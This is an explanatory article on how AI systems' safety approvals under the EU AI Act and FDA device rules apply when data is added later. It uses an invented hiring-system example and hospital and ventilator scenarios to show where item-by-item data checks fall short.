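# Re-checking data added to an AI system after its safety approval

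## What is approved, what is added later, and what a re-check is meant to do

Re-checking added data is a way to keep an AI system's safety approval in force while the system continues to receive data. Evaluators test and approve the system once, and at the same time they write rules that new data must meet before it enters the system. If the data meets the rules, nobody repeats the full evaluation. Developers want this shortcut because updates are frequent. Owners retrain models on new records, customers adapt them to their own work, and staff keep adding reference documents.

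### Training, fine-tuning and evaluation

The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. Training sets these weights. The training program gives the model an example, such as a job application, compares the output with the recorded answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across the whole dataset, often several times. Each example moves weights that thousands of other examples also move, rather than being stored as a separate record, so its effect is hard to locate or remove afterwards.

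Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. For example, a law firm can fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand of its own contracts. The training starts from the model's existing weights and adjusts them using the new data.

A safety evaluation tests one finished version of a system. Evaluators run it on inputs with known answers, compare its error rates between groups of people, try to provoke harmful outputs, and check the results against thresholds. The result is rarely a plain yes or no. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ordinary software with software that makes predictions. An engineer can check whether a database table exists, but a predictive component may give different results when the engineer runs the same code twice, so the team has to judge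 it over several runs and several portions of the data, against a range of acceptable outcomes.

The evaluators' findings apply to the version they evaluated. That version, with the documents that describe it, is the approved baseline. For robots, the safety survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that nobody may presume evidence from the earlier configuration still holds after a material change.

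### What "certification" amounts to

The word "approval" suggests a decision by an outside inspector, and medical devices in the United States come closest to that. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews them before sale, and *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes three main routes. A manufacturer can show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (510(k)), or ask for a new category for a novel device of low to moderate risk (De Novo). For a high-risk device, it must supply evidence of safety and effectiveness (premarket approval).

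Nearly all AI devices take the equivalence route. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counted 950 authorised AI devices up to June 2024, of which 924 came through 510(k) and only 4 through premarket approval. Even for medical devices, then, authorisation often rests on resemblance to an older product. Among 717 radiology devices with published documentation, 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively, on cases that came in after the study began. The FDA's experience does not yet extend to chatbots. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, none of the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026 uses generative AI.

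The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, including recruitment software, to undergo a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that a product meets specified requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) reports criticism of the Act for leaving this work to private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. No such body is involved for recruitment software. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) follows an "internal control" procedure. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a reprint of the relevant annex by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements,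 and verifies its development process and its arrangements for monitoring the product after sale.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of 2026, did not change that procedure. In Article 43, it replaces only the paragraph on products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It did change the dates, and the duties for hiring systems and the other uses on the same list apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

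General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have no comparable approval step. The Act places duties on their providers, but the evidence supporting a release comes mostly from the developer's own testing. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, developers involve outsiders in this testing by posting new versions on public comparison sites such as LMArena, sending a random share of existing users to the updated version, or giving selected corporate customers a private preview. CERRE also notes that general-purpose systems lack an initial assessment that fixes an intended purpose. A developer who wants to re-check added data must therefore first define its own baseline.

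These differences affect every later re-check. The rules for new data can build on the findings of a thorough original trial, but if the approval was based on a vendor's reading of its own paperwork, the rules will also miss whatever the vendor overlooked.

### How data gets in after approval

Periodic retraining is the simplest case. The owner gathers records from recent months, retrains the model from scratch or from its current weights, and replaces the old version with the new one. Each retraining has a definite batch of data and a definite date, so inspection is easy to schedule.

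When a customer fine-tunes a model, the company adding the data is not the one that ran the safety evaluation. The developer may never see the customer's data, and the customer may know little about what the evaluation covered, so someone has to give the customer the evaluation's criteria.

Users also supply data through ratings, corrections and overruled recommendations. Many developers can store this feedback and use it in the next round of training. With online learning, the system adjusts its weights during use, so there is no batch of data to inspect before training unless the developer builds in a holding stage. Medical regulators have been wary of online learning. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a Chinese rule that bars adaptive learning in devices during use and requires a locked algorithm, which gives the same result for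 the same input. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* says the EU's device rules assume a product that is static when it is certified, and warns that manufacturers may respond by freezing models that would benefit from an update.

Unlike all of these, a retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents that a model consults when answering. The software finds passages relevant to a question and places them in the model's input next to the question, without changing the weights. If a document turns out to be wrong or malicious, an administrator can delete it so that later answers no longer draw on it, though this doesn't correct answers already given. Deleting a file from the training archive, by contrast, leaves the weights as they are. CERRE's typology of changes reflects this difference by classifying fine-tuning and training on new human feedback as changes to the model, and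 the connection of additional data sources as a change to the surrounding system. It treats both kinds of change as ones that can alter a system's risk.

### The example: a hiring system

In a case from CERRE's paper, a retailer buys a system that screens job applications. The system has passed a conformity assessment for one purpose, ranking candidates against a competency profile for entry-level shop jobs. In one variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the most recent twelve months of applications. The data is the same kind as before, and the software gains no new function. CERRE notes that performance may shift slightly across demographic groups as a side effect, and uses the case to show how hard it is to tell routine maintenance from a change that needs a fresh assessment.

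The following figures are invented. Over twelve months the retailer received 20,000 applications, 10,000 from each of two groups. It hired 30% of each group, or 3,000 people from each. Each item of data is one application and its outcome, hired or rejected. In training, the model learns which features of an application are associated with being hired, and it ranks new candidates accordingly. The 20,000 items are the added batch. The version that went through the conformity assessment is the approved baseline.

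### The steps of a re-check

Applied to this system, the procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the vetting criteria at the time of approval. These are written pass-or-fail rules for data. The retailer's might require that an application is complete, that it dates from the right twelve months, that the outcome matches the personnel file, and that the text contains no health information. Early fixing matters because a team with a deadline and a doubtful dataset has every reason to loosen the rules.
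2. Record the batch. The retailer logs where each item came from and computes a content hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can then confirm that the data used in training is the data that somebody checked.
3. Test each item. An item-level check is a test whose result depends on one item alone, whatever else is in the batch. The rule on health information qualifies. A search for duplicates does not, because it compares items with one another.
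4. Admit or reject. Items that fail stay out, or go back for correction and a second test.
5. Decide whether the updated model needs a new evaluation. In the EU this turns on whether the update is a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. In the United States a manufacturer can obtain approval for a plan of future changes together with the device, a route that the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out.

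Developers already run the middle steps. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents that improve through further training, lists the checks that every selected training example passed before the training run. The hash of the example's request had to match a frozen record. Text reserved for the teacher model had to be present in the example but absent from what the student model would see. Each image had to resolve to a frozen file of the right size and hash, and no example could have more than four images. The example had to fit the model's input limit with room left for a reply of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and the pipeline treated any truncation as an error. The last step was a short trial run of the training process, after which training restarted from the original weights. The checks on single examples are strict, and a computer can perform all of them, but they cover integrity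 and format, not whether the example teaches the agent anything worth learning.

### The appeal, and the assumption underneath

The first advantage of a re-check is its low cost. *Iterative Data Curation with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) notes that automated tests are generally cheap to run, while checking accuracy usually takes expensive manual work. Its procedure for revising a dataset therefore runs the automated tests first, and people check only the revisions that pass. The retailer could cheaply run a script that applies the rules on dates and completeness to 20,000 applications. A new conformity assessment would take lawyers and engineers far longer.

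A re-check is also predictable, because the retailer knows the rules a year ahead and can collect data to meet them. It is also more repeatable than model testing. Two clerks who apply the same clear rule to the same application should reach the same verdict, whereas Nemteanu and colleagues had to give up on a binary result for predictive software.

Claims about how safe a data re-check makes routine retraining need some care, because the best-known reassurance comes from a different kind of check. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes document-sorting software that retrains itself when enough new rows arrive, when the model reaches a certain age, or when the incoming data drifts, and argues that monthly retraining without anyone's permission can become a default setting. That argument depends on a gate that scores every retrained model on a small frozen set of examples, which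 never enter the training data, and rejects any model whose accuracy on them drops. The gate tests the retrained model itself, while a re-check of the data ends before that model exists.

A developer who relies on item-by-item re-checks assumes that a batch of acceptable items is an acceptable batch. Let c(x) = 1 if item x meets the vetting criteria and 0 if it fails. The re-check admits a batch B when c(x) = 1 for every x in B. The approval, however, requires that M(B), the model that results from training on B, still meets the thresholds of the original evaluation. No item-level check computes M(B), so the developer must also assume that a good dataset yields a good model.

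The first supposition is safe for some rules. If no application contains health information, the batch contains none, and the same goes for copyright, viruses and file formats. The supposition is not safe for a dataset-level property, which is a feature of the whole batch, such as a proportion or a correlation. The 30% hiring rate is an example. A single application has no hiring rate, so testing applications one at a time can't reveal that the rate is wrong. If the retailer deleted all 3,000 successful applications from one group, that group's hiring rate in the training data would drop from 30% to zero, but each of the remaining 17,000 applications would still pass.

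The AI Act's data requirement applies to whole data sets. Article 10, in the amended version on EUR-Lex, requires developers of high-risk systems that involve training models to use "training, validation and testing data sets" that meet its quality criteria. A provider that has vetted 20,000 applications one at a time has not yet shown that together they meet those criteria.

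## Deciding case by case whether added data needs fresh approval

Once a company has vetted a batch of data and updated its system, it has to decide whether the old approval still covers the updated system. For hiring software in the EU, the company that made the change decides this itself using the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, at least until an authority questions the decision. Companies that modify general-purpose models face a different test, based partly on how much computation they used.

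### The definition in Article 3(23)

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

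Purpose is the easier of the two to judge, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional or sales materials. New data doesn't alter any of these by itself. But if a vendor's brochure starts to advertise the hiring system as a tool for choosing whom to promote, the vendor has changed the purpose, even if the model is the same.

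It is harder to decide whether retraining affects compliance. The requirements cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Retraining bears on at least data governance and accuracy, since the batch becomes part of the training data and the new weights may be more or less accurate than the old ones. Nearly every unplanned retraining is a substantial modification if "affected" means that the provider has to demonstrate compliance again, but very few are if it means that the system no longer meets a requirement. CERRE proposes a middle course, with guidance based on significant effects on performance or on properties such as bias and robustness, and numerical thresholds where feasible.

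The Act's explanatory text leans towards the stricter reading. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system counts as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. Article 3(23) instead requires that compliance "is affected". The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, also uses "may affect". Retraining can always affect accuracy, so "may affect", taken literally, would cover almost every routine update that the provider had not planned for.

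CERRE opposes such a broad reading, arguing that providers would stop improving their systems to avoid another round of compliance work. It wants routine changes to generally stay outside the regime. That is sensible, but a provider can only claim that an update did not affect compliance if it has measured the updated model.

Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider determined in advance for a system that continues to learn are exempt.

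### What follows from a substantial modification

According to the European Commission's text of Article 43, a substantially modified system must go through a new conformity assessment whether it is going to other customers or staying with its current user. A retailer therefore can't avoid the assessment by keeping the retrained model in-house.

The retailer may also become the system's provider in law. CERRE explains that a third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on this role and its obligations. The vendor must then cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access. The Act does not appear to require the retailer to tell the vendor about the modification, so the vendor may not know that it has to help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds breaches of these cooperation duties to the infringements that carry fines.

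The time and work a new assessment takes depend on who carries it out. A provider of hiring software assesses it itself and keeps the documents ready for the market surveillance authority. A medical device often needs assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a public authority has designated to assess products. According to AESIA, approval of a device in Spain has taken roughly 6 to 12 months from application, and recently as long as 18. A notified body can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant to its work. If it refuses a certificate because the training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

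A new assessment need not start from nothing, though. The Act borrowed the idea of substantial modification from EU product law, where the Commission's Blue Guide of 2022 explains it. CERRE sets out the Guide's three criteria for treating a modified product as a new one:

- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
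- Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

The Guide treats software updates as maintenance so long as they do not affect compliance. It also says the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests or produce new documents for aspects that the modification does not affect. The Guide is not binding law, but the EU's Machinery Regulation contains a similar definition that applies from January 2027.

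For added data, the rule on repeat tests separates the parts of an evaluation that depend on the model's weights from the parts that don't. Suppose the original assessment of the hiring system tested how accurately the system ranks candidates, how its results differ between groups, whether it keeps proper logs, and whether staff can overrule a ranking. Retraining changes weights throughout the model, so the provider has to repeat the first two tests but can normally reuse the results on logs and overruling. Adding a document to a retrieval store doesn't change the weights, so tests of the model without the store remain valid, but any test of answers that draw on the store may give different results.

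A new assessment therefore takes less work beyond a data re-check than the phrase "full new conformity assessment" suggests. For hiring software, much of the extra work is running the retrained model on test cases, which a careful provider would do anyway.

### Applying the test to the hiring system

In CERRE's main version of the hiring case, which is the clearest, the retailer's HR department starts using the system on existing employees who are candidates for promotion. It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the original model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The purpose, the data and the functions have all changed. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment anticipated none of these changes.

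Routine retraining on the latest twelve months of applications changes only the data, and the new data is of the same kind as before. Whether it needs fresh approval depends on the size of the side effects. In an invented example, the vendor's assessment recorded that the system shortlisted 30% of one group and 29% of the other, and set a limit that the lower rate must be at least 80% of the higher. After the first retraining, the rates are 30% and 26%, a ratio of 87%. After the second, they are 30% and 23%, a ratio of 77%, which breaks the limit. The second retraining has clearly affected compliance. The first has moved the system towards the limit without crossing it, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that affects compliance.

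The retailer gets the percentages by running the retrained model, preferably on stored applications. If it tries the new version on a random share of live applicants, the trial may count as deploying a modified system, because the Act's exemption for research and development does not cover testing in real-world conditions. CERRE describes a regulated route for such trials of high-risk systems, which requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

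New kinds of data are harder to classify when the purpose stays the same. If the retailer added school transcripts to outside candidates' applications, the system would still rank people for entry-level shop jobs, but the original evaluation would not show how the model uses transcripts or whether they put one group at a disadvantage. CERRE lists retraining on new data sources among the cases that official guidance still needs to settle. There is a good argument for treating the addition as a substantial change unless tests show otherwise, because the old results cover a model that was not given transcripts.

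In another variant, the vendor replaces the hiring system's general-purpose model with a newer one, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. According to CERRE, whether the system then needs fresh approval depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such updates. Re-checking added data is of little use here because the retailer has added none, and it will rarely have access to the data an outside developer used to train the new model. It can only compare how the two versions rank the same candidates.

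Two further variants involve no new training data, so a company that watches only its incoming data would miss them. The retailer might use the system for all its job openings instead of just entry-level ones, or it might use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Both can alter who gets an interview, and CERRE regards both as ambiguous.

Most of these answers depend on what the provider wrote into the initial assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A provider that describes a wide range of uses and updates at the start must assess more before the sale but reassess less later. Describing a narrow range leaves the reassessment to whoever changes the system next.

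### Dates and missing guidance

The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring systems and the other uses on the same list. The Omnibus sets a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" from then on. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For a private retailer with an older hiring system, the size of an update can therefore decide whether the high-risk rules apply at all. Adding video analysis would probably count as a change of design, but retraining on another year of similar applications probably would not. The rule gives owners of old systems a reason to leave them as they are, even when better data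 would improve them.

The European Commission must by law develop guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Article 96* page, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes them in its plans for 2026, and CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. AESIA's guide has a section on substantial modification, but it only restates the legal triggers.

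Until the guidelines appear, companies can borrow from neighbouring fields. EU guidance on medical devices has a decision flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, assesses software updates by whether they open new routes of attack or change the likelihood or impact of a known risk. CERRE recommends copying the method but not the thresholds, because security is only one of the AI Act's concerns. A list of software changes also needs adapting to cover data, because retraining with identical code but different data can produce a model that treats applicants quite differently.

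### Modifying a general-purpose model

A company that fine-tunes a language model has no conformity assessment of that model to compare the result with. The legal question is therefore whether the company has changed the model enough to become the provider of a general-purpose model itself. The European Commission published guidelines on this on 18 July 2025, according to its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

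Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, describe the test from the point of view of compliance professionals. Under the guidelines, a modifier is presumed to have become a provider if the modification uses at least a third of the computing power used to train the original model. That figure is only indicative. Under paragraph 62, the overriding question is whether the modification could substantially change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models).

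A rough calculation shows how high the threshold is. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token: two to compute the output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes a model with 70 billion weights on its 20,000 applications, going through them once, and that the original training took 10²⁵ operations. At about 1,000 tokens each, the applications total 20 million tokens, so the fine-tuning takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁷) = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. By the same formula, the original training used about 24 trillion tokens. The threshold is one third of the original operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is about 400,000 times what the fine-tuning used. To reach it, the retailer would need about 8 trillion tokens, or roughly 8 billion applications.

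According to Endal and colleagues, the Commission deliberately set a high threshold for modifiers to become providers and expects only a few to meet it. Those who do have obligations only for the modification, mainly technical documentation and summaries, with heavier duties if the model poses systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, crossing the threshold does not require a new safety approval.

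Computation is a weak measure of added data because the formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. If the retailer deleted the 3,000 successful applications from one group, the dataset would be biased, yet training on the remaining 17,000 would take about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, 15% fewer than training on the complete dataset. Computation is a reasonable guide to how much new capability a modifier could have added, since that tends to take a lot of training, but it is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, since even small fine-tuning runs can weaken a model's safeguards. Endal and colleagues report that this problem was raised in the public consultation on the guidelines and that the Commission's AI Office acknowledged it.

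The threshold is also hard to apply, because a customer may not know how much computation the original developer used. It does not cover a retrieval store, which involves no training. Endal and colleagues cite a classification by the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg, who consider fine-tuning a substantial modification of a model but connecting an outside knowledge base probably an insubstantial one.

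Companies rely on that distinction. Endal and colleagues describe an IT service provider that sells chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company concluded that changing the prompts and connecting the bots to customers' internal documents did not make it the provider of a general-purpose model, but it keeps technical documentation as a precaution. Unique AI, a Swiss company whose software agents work for banks and insurers, obtained a legal opinion and reached a similar conclusion. It supplies context through retrieval and linked prompts, does not train models on client data, and rules out high-risk uses.

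That reasoning is sound for duties that apply to the model, but it does not show that the documents are harmless. Under CERRE's typology, adding data sources can change the risk of the surrounding system.

A fine-tuned model can also fall under the high-risk rules because of a new purpose. CERRE explains that a company that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much training it did. The retailer whose fine-tuning was 400,000 times below the compute threshold would still need a conformity assessment if it used the fine-tuned model to build a hiring tool.

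When nobody has built a dedicated tool, it can be unclear whether an employer falls under the high-risk rules. CERRE gives the example of HR staff who rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees side by side.

### When an update disturbs other systems

Each decision discussed so far concerns a single system, but CERRE's hospital case shows why that can be too narrow. A large hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. System B advises on the dose of anaesthetic and recommends more cautious doses for patients whom A rates as high-risk. System C monitors vital signs on the ward and sounds the alarm later for patients whom A rates as low-risk than for those it rates as high-risk, to spare staff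 false alarms. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly using C's estimates.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients. The update improves accuracy for elderly patients and follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so on its own it is probably not a substantial modification. However, Systems B and C now receive scores that are distributed differently from those their vendors used to validate them. CERRE warns that System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

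For example, suppose System C uses its sensitive alarm setting for anyone with a score above 60. Before the update, an 80-year-old patient scored 65 and got the sensitive setting. The updated System A gives the same patient 55, which is a better estimate of the risk of surgery. System C now uses the looser setting, so it reacts later if the patient deteriorates. C's vendor chose the cut-off of 60 because it worked well with the old scores, and nobody has tested it with the new ones.

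Checking each score as it enters System C would not catch the problem, because a score of 55 is a valid number in the permitted range, comes from an authorised source and belongs to the right patient. To find the problem, someone has to run System C on past patients with both the old and the new scores and compare the alarms.

The law does not clearly assign that job to anyone. The vendor of A has kept to its plan, and the vendors of B and C have changed nothing. The hospital connected the systems and is best placed to see the whole chain, but it did not develop any of them. CERRE considers the Act's provisions on written agreements between suppliers and on monitoring after sale the most relevant, but does not settle how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital. The hospital could refuse to install an update of System A until the vendors of B and C have tested their products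 with the new scores, but its contracts would need to give it that right and require advance notice of updates.

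## Approving future retraining in advance

A medical device manufacturer in the United States can ask the FDA to approve future retraining together with the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes it intends to make and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

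Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the section covers every kind of device and that plans are optional. A plan is only for changes that would otherwise need a new application, mainly those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, the manufacturer just keeps a record.

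The FDA issued the current edition of its guidance for AI devices on 18 August 2025, according to FDA's *Recent Final Medical Device Guidance Documents*. It replaced an edition of December 2024, and the differences appear to be small. *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reported that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December text had taken its definition of AI from a Biden executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The agency kept the procedure itself. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same parts, flowchart and six worked scenarios in the August edition, with the flowchart and scenarios on the same pages. The December text is therefore still a fair guide to the details.

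### The three parts of a plan

The manufacturer lists each planned change in the description of modifications. The FDA wants a short list of changes that are specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it will update the device, whether software or staff will make the change, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own.

The list can include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, if the data comes from the intended patients and from the same type and range of input signal. It can also include accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving the device for a subgroup of the original patients once there is enough data on them. Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects most plans not to change the conditions or patients the device is for, because it would find such changes hard to judge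 in advance.

The modification protocol contains the methods and pass marks for each change on the list. The FDA suggests a table that matches every change to its methods, so a reviewer can see which test supports which change.

The impact assessment covers benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. The manufacturer compares the device with each change to the unchanged device, explains how its tests control the risks, and considers the changes in combination. For example, retraining a monitor to give fewer false alarms might be safe on its own, and so might accepting readings from a new sensor, but a monitor with both changes could mistake a real emergency for noise from the new sensor.

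### The four elements of the protocol

The first element, data management, comes closest to providing vetting criteria. The December edition has an appendix of questions for manufacturers, including some about individual records: which patients qualify for the dataset, what happens to a record with missing values, which records are too poor in quality to use, and what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting records.

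The FDA also asks about the dataset as a whole, including how sex, age, race and disease will be distributed in it, how many sites will supply data, and whether the manufacturer will take consecutive cases or a random sample. It asks how the manufacturer will limit the harm from excluding records that fail its quality checks, because strict checks on individual records can make the dataset less representative of the patients the device will be used on.

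The manufacturer must also describe its reference standard, the method for deciding the right answer for each record. If clinicians decide, the FDA asks for their number and qualifications, what information they see and how the manufacturer settles disagreements. It also asks whether the method differs from the one used for the original authorisation. Developers must not have access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data.

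Under re-training, the manufacturer states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger re-training, such as a set amount of new data, a date, or a shift in the incoming data. It also explains how it will limit overfitting, where a model learns quirks of its training examples and does worse on new cases.

A performance evaluation determines whether the retrained model can go into use. The manufacturer compares the model with both the original device and the latest version, and checks that features it did not mean to change have not got worse.

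One of the FDA's scenarios involves a monitor that warns of sudden deterioration in intensive care. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity, the share of real episodes that the monitor detects. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so the following numbers are invented. The original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points, which puts the pass mark at 87%. The retrained model detects 890 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89%. Because a sample gives only an estimate, the manufacturer calculates a lower confidence limit:

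lower limit = p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share detected, n is the number of episodes, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% limit. The lower limit is 87.4%, so the model passes. If the model had detected 178 of 200 episodes, also 89%, the limit would have been 85.4% and it would have failed. A pass mark therefore means little unless the manufacturer also fixes the test size and the calculation.

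If a model fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. The manufacturer may test again only if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. Without that restriction, a weak model with a 20% chance of passing on each fresh test set would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

The last element, update procedures, covers installation, labelling, notices to users and monitoring in use. The FDA asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version. It also asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model, and whether the manufacturer will tell those patients about any clinically important differences in the results.

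### From a finished update to a decision

With a retrained model in hand, the manufacturer works through the FDA's flowchart:

1. Is the change in the description of modifications? If not, the manufacturer applies the ordinary rules for device changes, under which it may or may not need a new application.
2. Did the manufacturer follow the protocol's methods, and did the model meet its performance specifications? If so, it documents the change and releases the update without a new application.
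3. If the change is on the list but the manufacturer departed from the protocol, it again applies the ordinary rules. It will probably need a new application, because plans list only changes that are significant enough to require one.

The FDA considers it a deviation if a manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan. Examples include failures in data management or retraining, and missed performance criteria. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", the legal terms for a product that a company may not ship across state lines. The FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer can skip a planned change, or file a new application for it instead, without deviating from the plan.

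The examples of deviations include missing a performance criterion, yet the protocol sets out what the manufacturer should do with a model that fails. The sensible reading is that a manufacturer follows its plan if it shelves the failed update, and breaks the law if it releases it.

A manufacturer can't simply lower the pass mark after a bad test result, because changing the plan generally requires a new application too. As a further safeguard, a manufacturer that claims its new product is equivalent to a device with a plan must compare the product with the device as it was before any changes under the plan. Once the FDA has cleared an updated version through a later application, that version can be used for the comparison.

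### A retraining that needed a new application

The FDA describes a scenario, with two possible outcomes, in which software recommends ventilator settings and a healthcare provider then enters them into the machine. When the manufacturer first applied, it had too little data on patients with a particular condition. It plans to retrain the model on data from these patients, adapting it to each site, so that the recommended air volumes vary less.

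In the successful version, the manufacturer gathers the new data, retrains the model and checks its recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events. The results meet the acceptable rates already set in the protocol, so the manufacturer updates the labelling and installs the new model only at the sites it suits, without needing a new application.

In the other version, the manufacturer retrains the same model for the same purpose but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA says the manufacturer needs a new application.

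The new standard in the scenario need not be worse. Suppose the protocol relied on three specialists who judged the best settings from patients' notes, and the manufacturer switched to a measurement of oxygen in the blood. Every record could be accurate, and the retrained model could be better. However, the manufacturer chose its pass marks for scores against the specialists' judgement, and the same score against a blood measurement may represent a different level of safety. A check on single records could catch this problem if each record shows how the right answer was determined and the vetting criteria name the permitted method.

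In another scenario, a manufacturer has software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The manufacturer uses the same database of images to train the model to find pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the new function is as accurate as the old one. It still needs a new application, because the plan covers only feeding tubes. No check of the data would reveal this, since the images have not changed.

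### The European exemption for planned changes

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial conformity assessment. The provider must also have described the change and its effect on the system's performance in the technical documentation. Annex IV also requires this documentation to explain the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

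The phrase "continues to learn" clearly covers a model that adjusts itself during use, but it may or may not cover a hiring model that stays fixed all year until the vendor retrains it. The vendor may not need to settle this, because the general definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment.

The FDA asks how the manufacturer will collect, label and separate its data, and reviews the answers before authorising the plan. Its guidance isn't binding, but the manufacturer must follow the methods it described once the FDA has authorised them. The AI Act instead sets legal standards for the data itself. Under Article 10, data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must still meet these standards when Article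 43(4) exempts it from a new assessment. It chooses its own methods, and for hiring software no outside body reviews the plan before the system goes on sale.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Hiring software carries this risk because its rankings affect whom the retailer hires, and those decisions become next year's training data. Even if every record matches the personnel file, the batch can still repeat the model's earlier mistakes.

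A written plan would settle some of the arguments about routine retraining. Suppose the hiring system's vendor had planned to retrain it every January on the previous twelve months of applications, and to release the new model only if it kept its accuracy and the lower group's shortlisting rate was at least 80% of the higher group's. In the earlier example, the first retraining produced a ratio of 87%. Lawyers could dispute whether that affected compliance, but under the plan it would be an expected result, and the vendor could release the model if it also kept its accuracy. The second retraining produced a ratio of 77%, so the vendor could not release that model.

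### How often manufacturers report retraining

Kevin Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, examined updates to FDA-authorised medical AI devices. Manufacturers reported updating fewer than 2% of all the devices by retraining on new data. Updates that added new functions or marketing claims were far more common.

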